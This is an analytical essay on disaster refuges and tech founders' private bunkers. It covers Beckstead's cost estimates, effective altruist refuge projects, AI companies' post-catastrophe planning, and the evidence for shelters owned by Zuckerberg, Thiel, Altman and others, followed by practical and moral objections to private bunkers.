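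| Catastrophe | Why a refuge might not matter |
|---|---|
| Hostile AI or alien invasion | The attacker could probably destroy the refuge |
| Earthquake or hurricane | Too many people survive elsewhere |
| Climate change or a nearby supernova | The environmental damage lasts too long |
| Engineered pandemic | Very isolated people would probably survive too |
| Global food crisis | Other groups could hoard and defend food |
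| Social collapse | Many farmers and hunters survive outside |

Many people already live in places that could act as refuges. American nuclear submarines usually carry more than 100 people and can stay underwater for over 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples know how to live without modern technology. Switzerland has shelter space for its entire population, and its communal bunkers hold food for four and a half months. Beckstead also counts private shelters, and one American company, Radius Engineering, estimated that 10,000 people had access to shelters it had built. Private bunkers may therefore add slightly to humanity's resilience, but each new one adds less because other refuges already exist.

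These substitutes also have weaknesses. Submarine crews were all male for a long time, and they eventually run out of food. Hunter-gatherers might take thousands of years to redevelop industry, if they ever did. A refuge could bring together tools, food and people with useful skills who have agreed in advance to work as a group. Beckstead finds this advantage more promising than the chance that a refuge would hold the only survivors. After a food crisis, a secret refuge might also keep supplies that an open community would have to share until everyone starved. Secrecy appeals to private bunker owners for the same reason, since they might otherwise have to share their food with hungry neighbours.

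The case Beckstead found least likely may now deserve more weight. Beckstead thought a pandemic would have great difficulty reaching every isolated group, but allowed that someone might engineer one to spread through animals or the environment. Mirror bacteria might spread this way. They would reach uncontacted tribes through the air, and submarine crews would be exposed when they had to surface. People behind very good filters could then be the only survivors, though a refuge would only give them more time.

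Beckstead also distinguishes the cost of saving a life from the cost of making future generations possible. Suppose a $100 million refuge houses 100 people, there is a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe in which it matters, and the people inside would then have an 80 percent chance of surviving. Even if all of them would otherwise have died, the refuge saves four lives on average, at $25 million each, which is far more than it costs to save a life with malaria nets.

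The result is very different for someone who gives future generations enough weight. Effective altruists have discussed a benchmark of $100 million to $1 billion for each cut of 0.01 percentage points in existential risk. At the lower figure, the $100 million refuge is worth building if it would save humanity in one of every 400 relevant catastrophes. At the higher figure, one in 4,000 is enough. Beckstead's argument suggests that such cases are rare, but nobody can say with much confidence whether they are rarer than these thresholds.

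Even so, Beckstead guesses that nuclear security, measures against dangerous pathogens and ways of rapidly increasing food production after a disaster would do more than refuges to prevent permanent collapse. They would also save many more people in disasters that humanity would survive anyway. Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014) says that an earlier version of Beckstead's investigation, funded by GiveWell, reached "a relatively pessimistic conclusion". *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, by Alexey Turchin and Brian Green, also puts prevention first and calls survival in refuges "plan B".

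### From refuge projects to a product

Interest in building refuges peaked in 2022. A small group that included the researcher who posts as Linch worked part-time on a plan and reported that funders might be interested if it found a good team. The research organisation Rethink Priorities published the group's three reasons for wanting a refuge. Scientists inside could work on vaccines or treatments in relative safety, survivors could help rebuild civilisation, and the refuge could preserve "important cosmopolitan values". Someone would have to choose those values, however, and a refuge that selected people for their opinions would start to resemble a private shelter for a movement.

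Money may have driven some of the enthusiasm. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor to effective altruist causes, seemed likely to fund such projects until it collapsed in November 2022. A memo linked to its foundation had suggested buying the island nation of Nauru for a shelter. EA Forum's *Refuges*, a reading list on the subject, includes 11 posts from 2022 but only three from 2025. Post counts are a crude measure of activity, but a drop that large suggests that many people moved on.

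One of those three announced a project called Survival Sanctuaries. Other funders had different priorities. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* lists mostly preventive priorities for its 2025 grant programme: diplomatic channels, research and better capacity to reduce risks, with a focus on competition between the United States, Russia and China.

The clearest survivor of the 2022 projects is Ulrik Horn's company, Fønix. It was announced as a civilisational resilience project with the ultimate aim of lowering the risk of human extinction, and the effective altruism group in Sweden supported it. Horn later changed the plan, and the company turned to selling its $39,000 shelter to private buyers.

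Prepping and building refuges for humanity can support each other. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000* explains that charitable funds had paid for some of the early work but were too small for large-scale production. Private buyers could pay for the company to make and test the first shelters, which they might use as guest rooms in the meantime. The author hopes that governments would then be ready to produce thousands in an emergency. More than about 100 shelters in a fairly small area might be enough to reduce existential risk, because they could hold enough people to start a new population. At six people each, 100 shelters would hold 600 people, well above Hanson's figure of 100.

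The sums are encouraging only if the owners are at home, have working filters and enough food, and can meet safely. Buyers who choose a shelter to protect their own families have little reason to live near one another or to bring the skills a new society would need. In reply to criticism, the post's author agreed that adding up the cost of materials does little to establish cost-effectiveness, which would require an estimate of how much the shelters reduce existential risk. The larger benefit to humanity would probably come from a tested design that governments could copy, whatever the first buyers' motives.

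### AI companies plan for the day after

Some preparations are harder to classify. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what might follow an AI disaster. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet connections or even power and water. They also expected the public and politicians to turn against the industry. Many industry insiders told Curi that a major event would happen within six to 12 months.

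OpenAI said its teams discuss a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many industries normally plan for disasters they don't want, as airlines do when they rehearse for crashes. It would be strange for a company to expect a disaster and make no plans.

The difference lies in whose losses the plan would reduce. If a company practises detecting runaway AI agents, shutting them down and helping a water company restore its service, it strengthens the response layer, which reduces the risk to humanity even if the company also benefits. Such work might also make officials more willing to order an emergency shutdown, because they would know that hospitals and power stations could cope.

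Preparing for the revolt is mostly self-defence. According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives know regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe. They assume Democrats would try to shut down AI quickly. A company that persuades Congress to pass a milder law reduces its own losses from the disaster, much as a bunker protects its owner.

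Self-defence can still be legitimate. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that attackers targeted the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, twice in one week in April, and guarding a house is justified even if it does nothing to protect humanity. Companies might also face blame for a disaster they did not cause, since anyone can download capable models from other developers. Some of the education they offer lawmakers could help everyone, because politicians who learn about AI only after a catastrophe may pass a law that damages the economy without making the next attack less likely. But the companies have a large financial interest in what Congress learns, so lawmakers should get the same lesson from people without that interest.

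The incentive problem also applies to companies. A company that expects to lose 90 percent of its value after a disaster has more reason to prevent one than a company whose lobbying has reduced the expected loss to 40 percent. Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'* (2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as concluding from the report that AI companies are racing to build a technology they can't control, and that Congress must pause advanced AI development now.

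The companies' defenders can point out that some company leaders have asked for restraint. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think no company can safely slow down alone, and who want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose limits on the whole field. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this a commons risk, where people know an activity is dangerous but carry on because they have failed to coordinate. Limits that bind every company would be prevention. Asking for them counts for more if the company also supports a specific law that would cost it money.

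The same test can help with the private planning. A company that expects to close anyway would gain much less from campaigning to soften the laws that follow a disaster. But if it told banks and water companies which weaknesses its exercises had found, that would protect their customers even if Congress shut it down the next day.

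## What is documented about wealthy founders' shelters

Founders rarely discuss their shelters, and most of what the public knows comes from four kinds of evidence. Planning records are good evidence of what someone wants to build, but seldom of why. The owner's statements are better evidence of motive, though owners can joke or downplay their plans. Named witnesses may know a great deal but also have something to sell. Anonymous claims are the weakest evidence, and a lot of writing about billionaires' bunkers depends on them.

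### Planning records

The best-documented shelter is on the Hawaiian island of Kauai and belongs to Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Meta. According to NDTV, the magazine Wired investigated his estate in 2023 using building plans and one undisclosed source familiar with the work. *Mark Zuckerberg insists the 5,000-square-foot underground structure…* (Smith, 2024) summarises Wired's findings. The estate covered 1,400 acres and was to include an underground shelter of more than 5,000 square feet (about 465 square metres), with its own energy and food supplies. The shelter had an escape hatch and a metal and concrete door that appeared to be blast-resistant.

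When Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Zuckerberg whether the space was a doomsday bunker, he said it was "just like a little shelter" and "like a basement". It is more than twice the size of the average American family home. The estate's two mansions cover 57,000 square feet, according to Stacy (2026) in *THE BUNKER CLASS*, a newsletter article that draws on Wired's reporting.

Ron Hubbard, who runs the bunker company Atlas Survival Shelters, gives a smaller figure. In an interview for Baxter's *Apocalypse now?*, he said he had designed the shelter for a five-figure fee, and that it covers about 2,000 square feet and cost around $2 million. Hubbard had signed a confidentiality agreement, but after six years he wanted to correct rumours of a $50 million bunker. He benefits from having a famous client, but he would have gained more by exaggerating the shelter's size and cost than by understating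 them. The plans may have grown after he finished his work, or Wired's figure may include passages and storerooms that he leaves out.

Either way, the shelter accounts for a small part of the spending. Hubbard's figures come to $1,000 a square foot. At that rate, even a 5,000-square-foot shelter would cost $5 million, less than 2 percent of Wired's $270 million estimate for the whole project.

Hubbard also says the label on the construction plans is "storm shelter". Kauai does have dangerous storms, and Hurricane Iniki damaged thousands of homes there in 1992. But Baxter points out that planning permission is hard to get for anything called a bunker, so an owner might choose the milder name whatever the purpose.

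Guthrie Scrimgeour, who investigated Zuckerberg's estate for Wired, had seen the planning documents and did not think they showed anything as large as the "vast underground city" that some of the building workers guessed Zuckerberg was creating, according to InsideHook's *The Billionaires and Their Doomsday Bunkers* (2024). The workers could not easily have known, because Zuckerberg had hired separate crews for different parts of the site and forbidden the crews to talk to one another.

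The estate has kept growing. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Investigative reporter delves into Mark Zuckerberg's land holdings on Kauaʻi* (2025) reports that Zuckerberg bought close to 1,000 more acres of ranchland, bringing his total to more than 2,000. SecurityLab's *Конец света по подписке* (2026), a Russian round-up of founders' preparations, puts the cost at more than $300 million and says the finished complex could house over 100 people. Those figures cover the houses and land as well, so they don't show that the shelter has grown.

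The published details don't include how finely the shelter filters its air or how many months of food it will hold. Without that information, nobody outside the project can tell whether the shelter would protect Zuckerberg's family from more than a hurricane or a few weeks of fallout.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became a New Zealand citizen in 2011, but the public learned of it only in 2017. *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (摩登AI, 2026), a Chinese article about Silicon Valley's escape plans, reports that in 2015 he bought 193 hectares near Wanaka, a lakeside town on the South Island. He later applied to build a large lodge, partly hidden in a hillside. The Queenstown Lakes council refused permission in August 2022 on environmental grounds.

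Baxter calls the proposed lodge "bunker-like", but setting a lodge into a hillside can also make it less conspicuous in a protected landscape. Harrison Dupré writes that Thiel intends to flee to New Zealand if society collapses, but she doesn't quote him or say how she knows. The records show that he has the right to live there and wanted to build there, but not that he wanted a refuge. The best-known part of the supposed refuge never received permission.

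SecurityLab reports that Thiel bought a mansion in Buenos Aires in 2026. Argentina exports food and is far from the most likely nuclear targets, so a house there could be useful after a nuclear war. He may also have bought it simply to spend time in the city.

### The owners' own words

Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told the New Yorker in 2016 that he tried not to think about disaster too much, but had "guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water", gas masks from the Israeli army and a large piece of land he could fly to in Big Sur, on the Californian coast.

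According to InsideHook, the dangers under discussion were viruses, nuclear weapons and rogue AI. Harrison Dupré mentions only AI, describing the stockpile as something Altman can turn to after "AI-inflicted armageddon". The supplies suit the other dangers better. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine after a nuclear explosion or reactor accident, but offers no protection against rogue AI.

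Altman later said in a 2025 podcast interview that he had basements made of reinforced concrete, but nothing he would call a bunker. In October 2026 he told Vanity Fair that his ranch can run without outside utilities and that he has a survivalist streak, which he attributed partly to his experience of COVID-19. SecurityLab reports that he denied having a bunker with an arsenal on its walls.

These statements are compatible, and the choice of word makes little difference to the protection. Even an ordinary basement gives useful shelter from fallout, and one with a thick concrete roof could give much more. Altman also unwinds at the ranch at weekends, without mobile phone service, according to Munis (2026) in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says his highly disciplined daily routine*. The ranch may not be the land in Big Sur that he mentioned in 2016.

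Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday* is a radio interview with Evan Osnos, who wrote a New Yorker article on the subject in January 2017. Steve Huffman, a co-founder of Reddit, told Osnos that he had food, guns, ammunition and motorcycles for getting out of town quickly. He had also had eye surgery to prepare, as Yishan Wong had. Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook manager, had bought five acres on an island in the Pacific Northwest and taken generators, solar panels and thousands of rounds of ammunition there. Neither man described an underground bunker, and their preparations are closer to those of Mills's 39 preppers, though with more money and ammunition.

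### A remark at OpenAI, and some rumours

Ilya Sutskever only talked about building a bunker. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that he told OpenAI colleagues, "We’re definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that is generally at least as capable as people. According to 摩登AI, he said this at a meeting with new researchers in the summer of 2023. The bunker was to protect the company's core scientists, and Sutskever added that going inside would be optional.

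Hao's account is good evidence that Sutskever proposed a shelter, since a researcher who was present told her about the meeting. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI had a plan to build one. No report identifies a site, a budget or a builder, and Sutskever left in 2024 to start another AI company. He also proposed the shelter for a workforce, so counting him among the founders who own bunkers would be misleading.

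There is even less evidence of shelters belonging to some other famous founders. Smith repeats rumours that Bill Gates has underground areas beneath all his homes and that Elon Musk has a facility of his own, but gives no plans or witnesses for either. Musk does have a company town in Texas, Starbase, whose residents voted by 212 to 6 in May 2025 to make it a city. Most of the voters had ties to his rocket company, SpaceX. SecurityLab includes Starbase in its round-up but acknowledges that there is no confirmation he created it to survive a catastrophe. Musk's stated backup is a proposed settlement on Mars, which he described in 2018 as a way to preserve a "seed of human civilization" through a third world war.

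### Reid Hoffman's guess

The most widely repeated statistic about billionaires' shelters is a guess by Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, quoted in Osnos's article. Osnos asked him how many of his fellow Silicon Valley billionaires had some "apocalypse insurance" in the form of a hideaway, and he answered "fifty-plus percent".

He was well placed to hear about such purchases, but he didn't count them, and people who had bought a hideaway were probably more likely to raise the subject with him than people who hadn't. He also compared the decision to buying a holiday home, and said the purchase could be a "safety blanket" for someone who was frightened. A house in New Zealand bought mainly for the skiing could therefore qualify, as long as escape was part of the reason for buying it.

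Suppose that 55 of 100 billionaires own a remote house of this kind and five of them have a bunker. Hoffman's guess would be right, but anyone who took it to mean that more than half had bunkers would overestimate the number elevenfold.

That confusion began in the same month as Osnos's article, when domain-b's *Silicon Valley elite preparing for apocalypse* (2017) explained Hoffman's insurance as something "like an underground bunker". Business Insider's *Silicon Valley billionaires are preparing for the apocalypse* kept the comparison with a safety blanket. Nearly ten years later, Stacy quotes both the percentage and the holiday-home comparison, but introduces them with "The rumor is not a rumor".

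The German newspaper Bild brought the guess back into the news in December 2026. *Búnkeres, islas y planes espaciales* (2026), from the Spanish service of the Russian state broadcaster RT, credits Hoffman but reports in the present tense that more than half of these billionaires already have some kind of protection. Vesti's *Миллиардеры из Кремниевой долины строят бункеры на случай апокалипсиса* (2026) omits his name and attributes the claim to "some estimates". Readers cannot tell from the Vesti article that these estimates were one man's guess from January 2017, before many of today's AI billionaires had made their money.

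Hoffman also said that talk of buying a house in New Zealand was "kind of a wink, wink, say no more". An estate agent quoted in NZEDGE's *Inside the Billionaire Doomsday Business Plan* said that none of his clients told him they were preparing for the end of the world. This hardly refutes Hoffman, because buyers who only hint at their reasons would not tell their estate agent either, but it does mean that nobody can check his figure by asking estate agents.

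### What the coverage of autumn 2026 adds

Interest in the subject revived in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. The Wall Street Journal reported that some Anthropic employees were looking at remote land. The headline of the Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) includes "Tech workers buy bunkers", but the article describes only staff scouting for properties. 摩登AI reports only that some early employees were considering a purchase so that they could leave quickly if AI went wrong.

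This was one of the few new claims that season. It concerns unnamed employees who may not have bought anything, but unlike most of the older stories, it connects AI with a wish for somewhere to go.

In late November the German magazine Der Spiegel published an article about how the "princes" of AI were preparing for catastrophe. Life.ru's *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису* (2026) summarizes it. Its examples of personal preparation are Zuckerberg's estate, Altman's list, Thiel's foreign property and Musk's Starbase, all already public. The more recent part, which Axios had reported in October, is about companies that model the effects of a large cyberattack.

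Life.ru dates Altman's list to 2016. The summary in РБК's *Spiegel рассказал, как «князья ИИ» готовятся к концу света* (2026) omits the date and describes Altman as stocking up on weapons, gold and medicine now. A reader could easily conclude that he had started stockpiling because of something OpenAI had recently built.

SecurityLab's article from the same week covers Altman's October remarks and Thiel's house in Buenos Aires. It also describes a 32,000-hectare ranch in the foothills of the Argentine Andes, which the entrepreneur Martín Varsavsky and five other investors bought in December 2023. By August 2026 the ranch had houses, geodesic domes and solar power stations. If its residents can farm it, the ranch is probably better suited to a long food shortage than a sealed bunker.

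The autumn's articles repeat the same three or four cases, so they are little evidence that founders had built many more shelters. They do show that editors and readers were more worried about AI.

### What the bunker builders say

Manufacturers are the main source for the size of the market, and they have an obvious interest in making bunkers seem popular. *Bild* (Говорит Москва, 2026), a Russian radio station's account of the Bild article, says builders have noticed rising demand in recent years. Hubbard told Baxter that business has boomed since 2020 and that his factory has a waiting list. He may be right, but private companies don't have to publish their sales, and buyers usually want secrecy. Jon and Eva Harris, who install armoured rooms in houses, say they sometimes work through middlemen and never learn who the client is.

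InsideHook cites a 2018 Bloomberg report that at least seven technology entrepreneurs had bought bunkers in New Zealand. The number came from a manager at Rising S, the Texas company that said it had sold them.

The sellers also disagree about who their customers are. Hubbard says almost all of his are very wealthy, especially technology billionaires. But he also says he has built thousands of bunkers, and the world has only a few thousand billionaires, most of them in other industries, so most of his customers must have much less money. Vivos, which offers 575 bunkers in South Dakota, says its clients include teachers and construction workers. It has a commercial reason to say so, because it markets bunkers as not only for the rich.

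Prices are easier to check, but an advertised price doesn't show that anyone paid it. The company Oppidum lists a 12,380-square-foot model from $60 million. Hubbard, who sells much cheaper bunkers, says that even the richest people don't spend a million dollars at a time and that many spend no more than half a million. He also says billionaires tend to prefer several modest bunkers, one at each home, to a single enormous one. That preference would make sense, because a shelter is useful only to someone who can reach it, but promoting it also helps Hubbard sell more bunkers.

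The best-documented commercial project is the Survival Condo in Kansas, a former missile silo that the developer Larry Hall spent about $20 million converting into underground flats. Osnos spent a night there and saw the cinema, the library and the screens that stand in for windows. His information on capacity and sales came from Hall, who said that the building could support 75 people indefinitely and that he had sold every unit except his own.

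### Which dangers the owners have in mind

Reports about shelters often supply a motive that the owner never gave. The dangers that the founders and executives are known to have named are these:

| Person | Danger named |
|---|---|
| Steve Huffman | A temporary collapse of government and its services |
| Antonio García Martínez | Political breakdown in the United States |
| Sam Altman | Viruses, nuclear war and AI; later, the experience of COVID-19 |
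| Ilya Sutskever | Governments trying to seize AGI |
| Mark Zuckerberg | None |
| Peter Thiel | None |

Osnos found that his interviewees thought less about what would start a collapse than about what would follow. They talked about epidemics, earthquakes, and failures of the internet and the power grid. Many expected order to break down gradually, giving them time to leave, rather than in a sudden disaster. They worried about AI largely because it might put people out of work and turn them against the industry responsible. Politics was also a concern. The entrepreneur Justin Kan recalled a call from a hedge-fund friend who thought a home overseas would be well worth having if Donald Trump turned out to be a dictator.

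When asked whether rogue AI motivated his clients, Hubbard said he did not think so. His answer covers only his own clients, who may not tell him everything.

The Anthropic employees come closest to preparing for AI itself, but "if AI goes wrong" could mean several things. Remote land might be very useful during a long cyberattack or a period of unrest, but almost useless against a misaligned superintelligence. The reports don't say which of these worried the employees.

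## The practical and moral objections to private bunkers

Most objections to private bunkers don't depend on the owners' motives, which are hard to establish. Critics argue that bunkers will fail their owners, let them escape harms they helped to cause, make them less careful, and can be used only by keeping other people out. Someone can accept one of these objections and reject the rest. The first two conflict, since a bunker that is sure to fail gives its owner no real escape.

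### Guards who no longer need wages

In 2017 Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist and a Marxist, went to a private resort to give a talk on the future of technology, for a fee of about half his annual salary as a professor. Rushkoff (2018) writes in *How tech's richest plan to save themselves after the apocalypse* that his audience turned out to be five very rich men from the hedge-fund world, who asked him questions instead of hearing a talk.

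The men wanted to know whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from climate change. Then the head of a brokerage firm, who had nearly finished an underground bunker, asked how he could keep authority over his security force "after the event". That was the group's term for whatever brought society down, from a virus to a nuclear explosion. The question took up the rest of the hour. The men considered locking up the food with combinations only they knew, putting disciplinary collars on the guards, and building robots to replace them.

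*Step this way and escape the apocalypse* (Rushkoff, 2022), a later version of the story, adds that at least two of the men were billionaires and that one had arranged for a dozen Navy SEALs to come to his compound when he gave the signal. Nobody can check any of this, because Rushkoff names neither the men nor the place. But the difficulty the men raised is real, whether or not he remembers the conversation accurately.

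Guards obey an employer because he pays them, and because the police and courts would punish them if they robbed him. In a collapse that makes money worthless and closes the courts, both reasons disappear, and the owner depends on armed guards who might do better without him. If so, his bunker is likely to fail in the kind of collapse he built it for.

Suppose an owner and seven companions hire a dozen guards and store enough food for all 20 people for a year. If the guards drive out the other eight, the food will last them 20 months. The men's proposed remedies do little to remove this incentive. A lock that only the owner can open gives the guards a reason to keep him alive, but also a reason to hurt him until he opens it. The owner would have to persuade armed guards to put on the collars, and robots need technicians and parts.

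Rushkoff told the men to treat their guards as friends now, and says they rolled their eyes. It was good advice, but the owner would probably have to make room for the guards' families as well. If each guard brought three relatives, the bunker would have to hold 56 people instead of 20. Grain and beans for the extra 36 would cost only about $12,000 a year, but space, air and water would cost far more.

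Some rich people have already noticed this problem. Robert Dugger, a former hedge-fund partner, recalled a dinner in New York where guests described how they would fly their families to ranches or foreign homes. One guest asked whether they would also take the pilot's family and the maintenance crew. By the end, most agreed they couldn't run.

A guard's loyalty also depends on how long he expects the disaster to last. Suppose the owner promises him $1 million to stay at his post until order returns. If the guard thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it will, the promise is worth $900,000 to him, and he has to worry about prison if he turns on his employer. If he thinks the chance is 1 percent, the promise is worth $10,000. The risk that guards will turn on the owner is therefore severe in a permanent collapse but fairly mild in a disaster that lasts a month.

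### Spare parts, medicine and neighbours

Rushkoff calls closed underground systems "preposterously brittle". If mould gets into a sealed indoor garden, the owner can't send out for fresh soil. Private islands have a similar weakness, because they rely on boats and planes for basic supplies, and someone has to service and replace their solar panels and water filters.

These problems also get worse with time. Suppose a bunker depends on five machines, such as its fan and its water pump, and each has a 10 percent chance per year of breaking down in a way that nobody inside can fix. The chance that all five are still working is 96 percent after a month, 59 percent after a year and 7 percent after five years. A spare for each machine raises the one-year figure to about 95 percent, if someone knows how to fit it. Medical care is harder to duplicate. Insulin has to stay cold and eventually expires,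 and surgery requires a surgeon in the bunker. Larry Hall said that the residents of his Survival Condo in Kansas include two doctors and a dentist, but they would have to get there before they could treat anyone.

Isolation is itself a handicap, according to the political scientist Daniel Aldrich, who lost his home to Hurricane Katrina. In Heinberg's interview *Social capital and community resilience* (2026), Aldrich describes comparing 225 neighbourhoods and villages after four disasters: the earthquakes in Tokyo in 1923 and Kobe in 1995, the 2004 tsunami in India, and Katrina. Places with denser social networks recovered faster, even if they were poor and badly damaged. Social ties predicted recovery better than wealth, damage or aid did.

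Social ties can also save lives within minutes. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, people on the coast had about 40 minutes before the tsunami arrived. In *Recovering from disasters*, Aldrich reports on a study of more than 130 cities, towns and villages there, which found lower death rates where residents trusted and interacted with each other more, even after he and a colleague allowed for the height of the waves and the seawalls. Residents had knocked on doors and carried elderly people to safety. A founder who flies in to an estate where he knows only his staff can't expect much help of that kind.

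The full title of Aldrich's article says that social networks matter more than bottled water and batteries, which goes further than his evidence. He compared social ties with seawalls, wealth, damage and aid, but he doesn't list household supplies among the factors. He also accepts that material aid saves lives in the first hours. Strong local ties don't help everyone, either. After the Tokyo earthquake, mobs attacked Korean residents, and Aldrich thinks tight solidarity within neighbourhoods contributed to the violence. A close-knit community might also be hostile to a rich stranger with a full storeroom.

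Connections to powerful people also help, and founders have many. In the two years after the tsunami, the towns that rebuilt best tended to be the ones that had sent more powerful representatives to Tokyo. Such connections help much less without a working government to lobby.

All these difficulties are worst in long disasters, and a shelter only has to last as long as the disaster does. During a few weeks of fallout, the guards still expect to need their wages, the pump probably still works, and the owner doesn't need his neighbours' crops. Even Rushkoff accepts that a private island may be a good place to wait out "a temporary plague".

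But an ordinary house with good supplies does almost as well in most short disasters, so this reply mainly supports bunkers built for heavy fallout or a very deadly airborne disease.

### Escaping the damage

Rushkoff also objects on moral grounds. He uses "the Mindset" to mean the belief that the winners of the digital economy can somehow leave the rest of humanity behind. People who believe this, he says, think they have succeeded if they earn enough money to insulate themselves from the damage they do by earning it. He compares them to someone trying to build a car fast enough to escape its own exhaust.

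One moral objection is that people who create a danger owe something to those it threatens. Some investors and founders have made their fortunes in ways that make disasters more likely. If they prepare to escape while everyone else suffers the consequences, they are abandoning people they have a duty to help.

In a sympathetic review, *Why Billionaires Are Obsessed With the Apocalypse*, Pollen (2024) defines the Mindset more broadly, as a tendency to put technological progress ahead of human interests. Pollen also explains what Rushkoff calls the "dumbwaiter effect". Thomas Jefferson's dumbwaiter kept the enslaved people who served dinner out of his guests' sight, though it seemed to be a labour-saving device. Rushkoff thinks today's billionaires also want to push the people harmed by their businesses out of sight.

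A less sympathetic review in The Conversation calls the term "frustratingly vague". It sometimes means roughly libertarianism and elsewhere covers growth-based capitalism, colonialism and narcissism. Rushkoff describes the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein as a model billionaire prepper, though there is no record that Epstein expected society to collapse or prepared for it. The reviewer adds that Rushkoff interviewed none of the technology billionaires he writes about, so he doesn't really know what motivates them.

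The term's vagueness is a serious fault. If one term covers Elon Musk's rockets, Mark Zuckerberg's virtual worlds and a broker's worries about his guards, it is hard to think of anything a billionaire could do that would count as evidence against it. The argument about duty is stronger without the term, because it depends only on whether a particular person caused a particular danger.

Owning a shelter does not by itself harm anyone. If Zuckerberg filled his with concrete, nobody else on Kauai would be safer. Suppose two founders own identical bunkers, but one made a fortune from accounting software and gave most of it away, while the other sold a dangerous product and kept the money. Any moral difference between them lies in what they sold and what they gave, so the charge that bunker owners are abandoning everyone else has to rest on harm they caused or help they withheld.

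Whether sheltering in a private bunker wrongs other people depends on the disaster. A man who got rich from online payments did nothing to cause hurricanes or nuclear weapons, and he wrongs nobody by sheltering from them. The case is different for the head of an AI company who thinks his own product might cause a catastrophe. Max Levchin, the PayPal co-founder, dislikes the sense in Silicon Valley that its leading figures must be spared "even if it's our own failure". But the executive's main wrong would be exposing other people to a danger they never agreed to, which he would be doing even without a bunker.

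Taking shelter might itself be wrong if the executive has a duty to stay. Most people would condemn a ship's captain who took the first seat in a half-empty lifeboat, even though he took nobody's place, because his job is to get the others off the ship. An executive who has assured the public that a risk is worth taking may have a similar duty to help shut the system down if it goes wrong. He could own a bunker without breaching that duty, but he could not go inside while he was still able to help.

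Rushkoff describes one plan for a private refuge that was also meant to help people outside it. J. C. Cole, a former president of the American chamber of commerce in Latvia, offered investors a place on a guarded farm near New York for $3 million. The money would also buy them a stake in a network of local farms, which would make the region less dependent on long supply chains. Cole reasoned that people are less likely to storm the gates if they already have food.

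By 2022 he had found no investors. Rushkoff takes this as a sign that most billionaire preppers would rather prepare alone, but people have many good reasons to turn down an unproven $3 million farming venture.

### Whether people with an exit do less

The sociologist Andrew Szasz calls private protection against public dangers an "inverted quarantine", because people isolate themselves from a threat that has grown too big to isolate. *Shop Till You Drop?*, a 2008 review of his book in The New Atlantis, lists fallout shelters, gated communities and bottled water among his examples. Szasz thinks such purchases have replaced the public spirit that once led people to campaign for safety and a clean environment.

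With bunkers, the worry is that influential owners who feel safe will do less to prevent disasters, leaving everyone else in more danger. The earlier arithmetic suggested that this effect is large only when the owner is powerful, selfish and well protected, but it is not evidence of how real people behave.

Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020), in *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*, tested in a laboratory how private protection affects cooperation, using 50 groups of four. In each round, members had an average of 90 units to spend. They would lose whatever they had left unless the group raised 180 units for a shared solution or they bought a private one. The researchers compare this to building a dam around a whole village or around one house. Without a private option, 78 percent of the groups funded the shared solution. As private protection got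 cheaper, cooperation declined. At a price of 45 units, none of the groups with equal resources funded the shared solution, and 93 percent of their members bought private protection.

In that last result, building separately wasted nothing, because four private dams at 45 units each cost 180 units, the same as the shared one. Founders have more in common with the richer members of the unequal groups, in which two people had 120 units and two had 60. When a private dam cost 65 or 75 units, only the richer pair could afford one. Across the unequal groups, richer members frequently contributed nothing to the shared dam, while poorer members contributed a larger share of their units and ran the highest risk of losing everything. Richer members who cared more about other people's welfare, as measured in a separate task, contributed more.

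The experiment is good evidence that having a way out can weaken cooperation, but it is a poor guide to how much a bunker would weaken it. The private dams in the laboratory always worked, while a bunker might not. They also took a large share of the buyer's money, which left less for the group, whereas a billionaire can buy a bunker and still have almost as much to spend on prevention. Another experiment on shared risks, *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, found that richer players were generally reluctant to sacrifice their wealth for the joint effort. If wealth itself causes this reluctance, a founder who gave up his bunker might not become more public-spirited.

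Surveys about climate change suggest the opposite. In *Hand in Hand*, Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2015) questioned about 900 people in Britain and Switzerland. Those willing to prepare for the effects of climate change were usually also willing to cut emissions, probably because both depend on believing that the danger is real. But the samples were not representative, and the preparations included public projects such as flood protection, which don't help anyone leave others behind.

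The effect might also work through public debate. Peeters (2025), in *Doubling down on emissions reductions*, argues that relying on adaptation creates a moral hazard, meaning that people are less careful about a danger when they expect to be protected from it. A government that expects to build seawalls could put off emission cuts, even if most voters want both.

The New Atlantis review offers a counterexample to Szasz. When chemicals called CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, people could protect themselves with sunscreen, but governments restricted the chemicals anyway. The reviewer also argues that cities improved partly because families were free to leave. The city example doesn't carry over well to bunkers, because a city loses taxpayers when families move out, while nobody responsible for preventing a nuclear war loses anything comparable when a founder builds a shelter.

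Some founders have both prepared for disaster and supported efforts to prevent it. Sam Altman, who has reinforced basements, asked American senators in 2023 to require licences for the most powerful AI models. Peter Thiel, who tried to build a lodge in New Zealand, was an early donor to a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Dugger said most of the worried rich people he knew gave a lot of money to good causes while investing in ways to escape.

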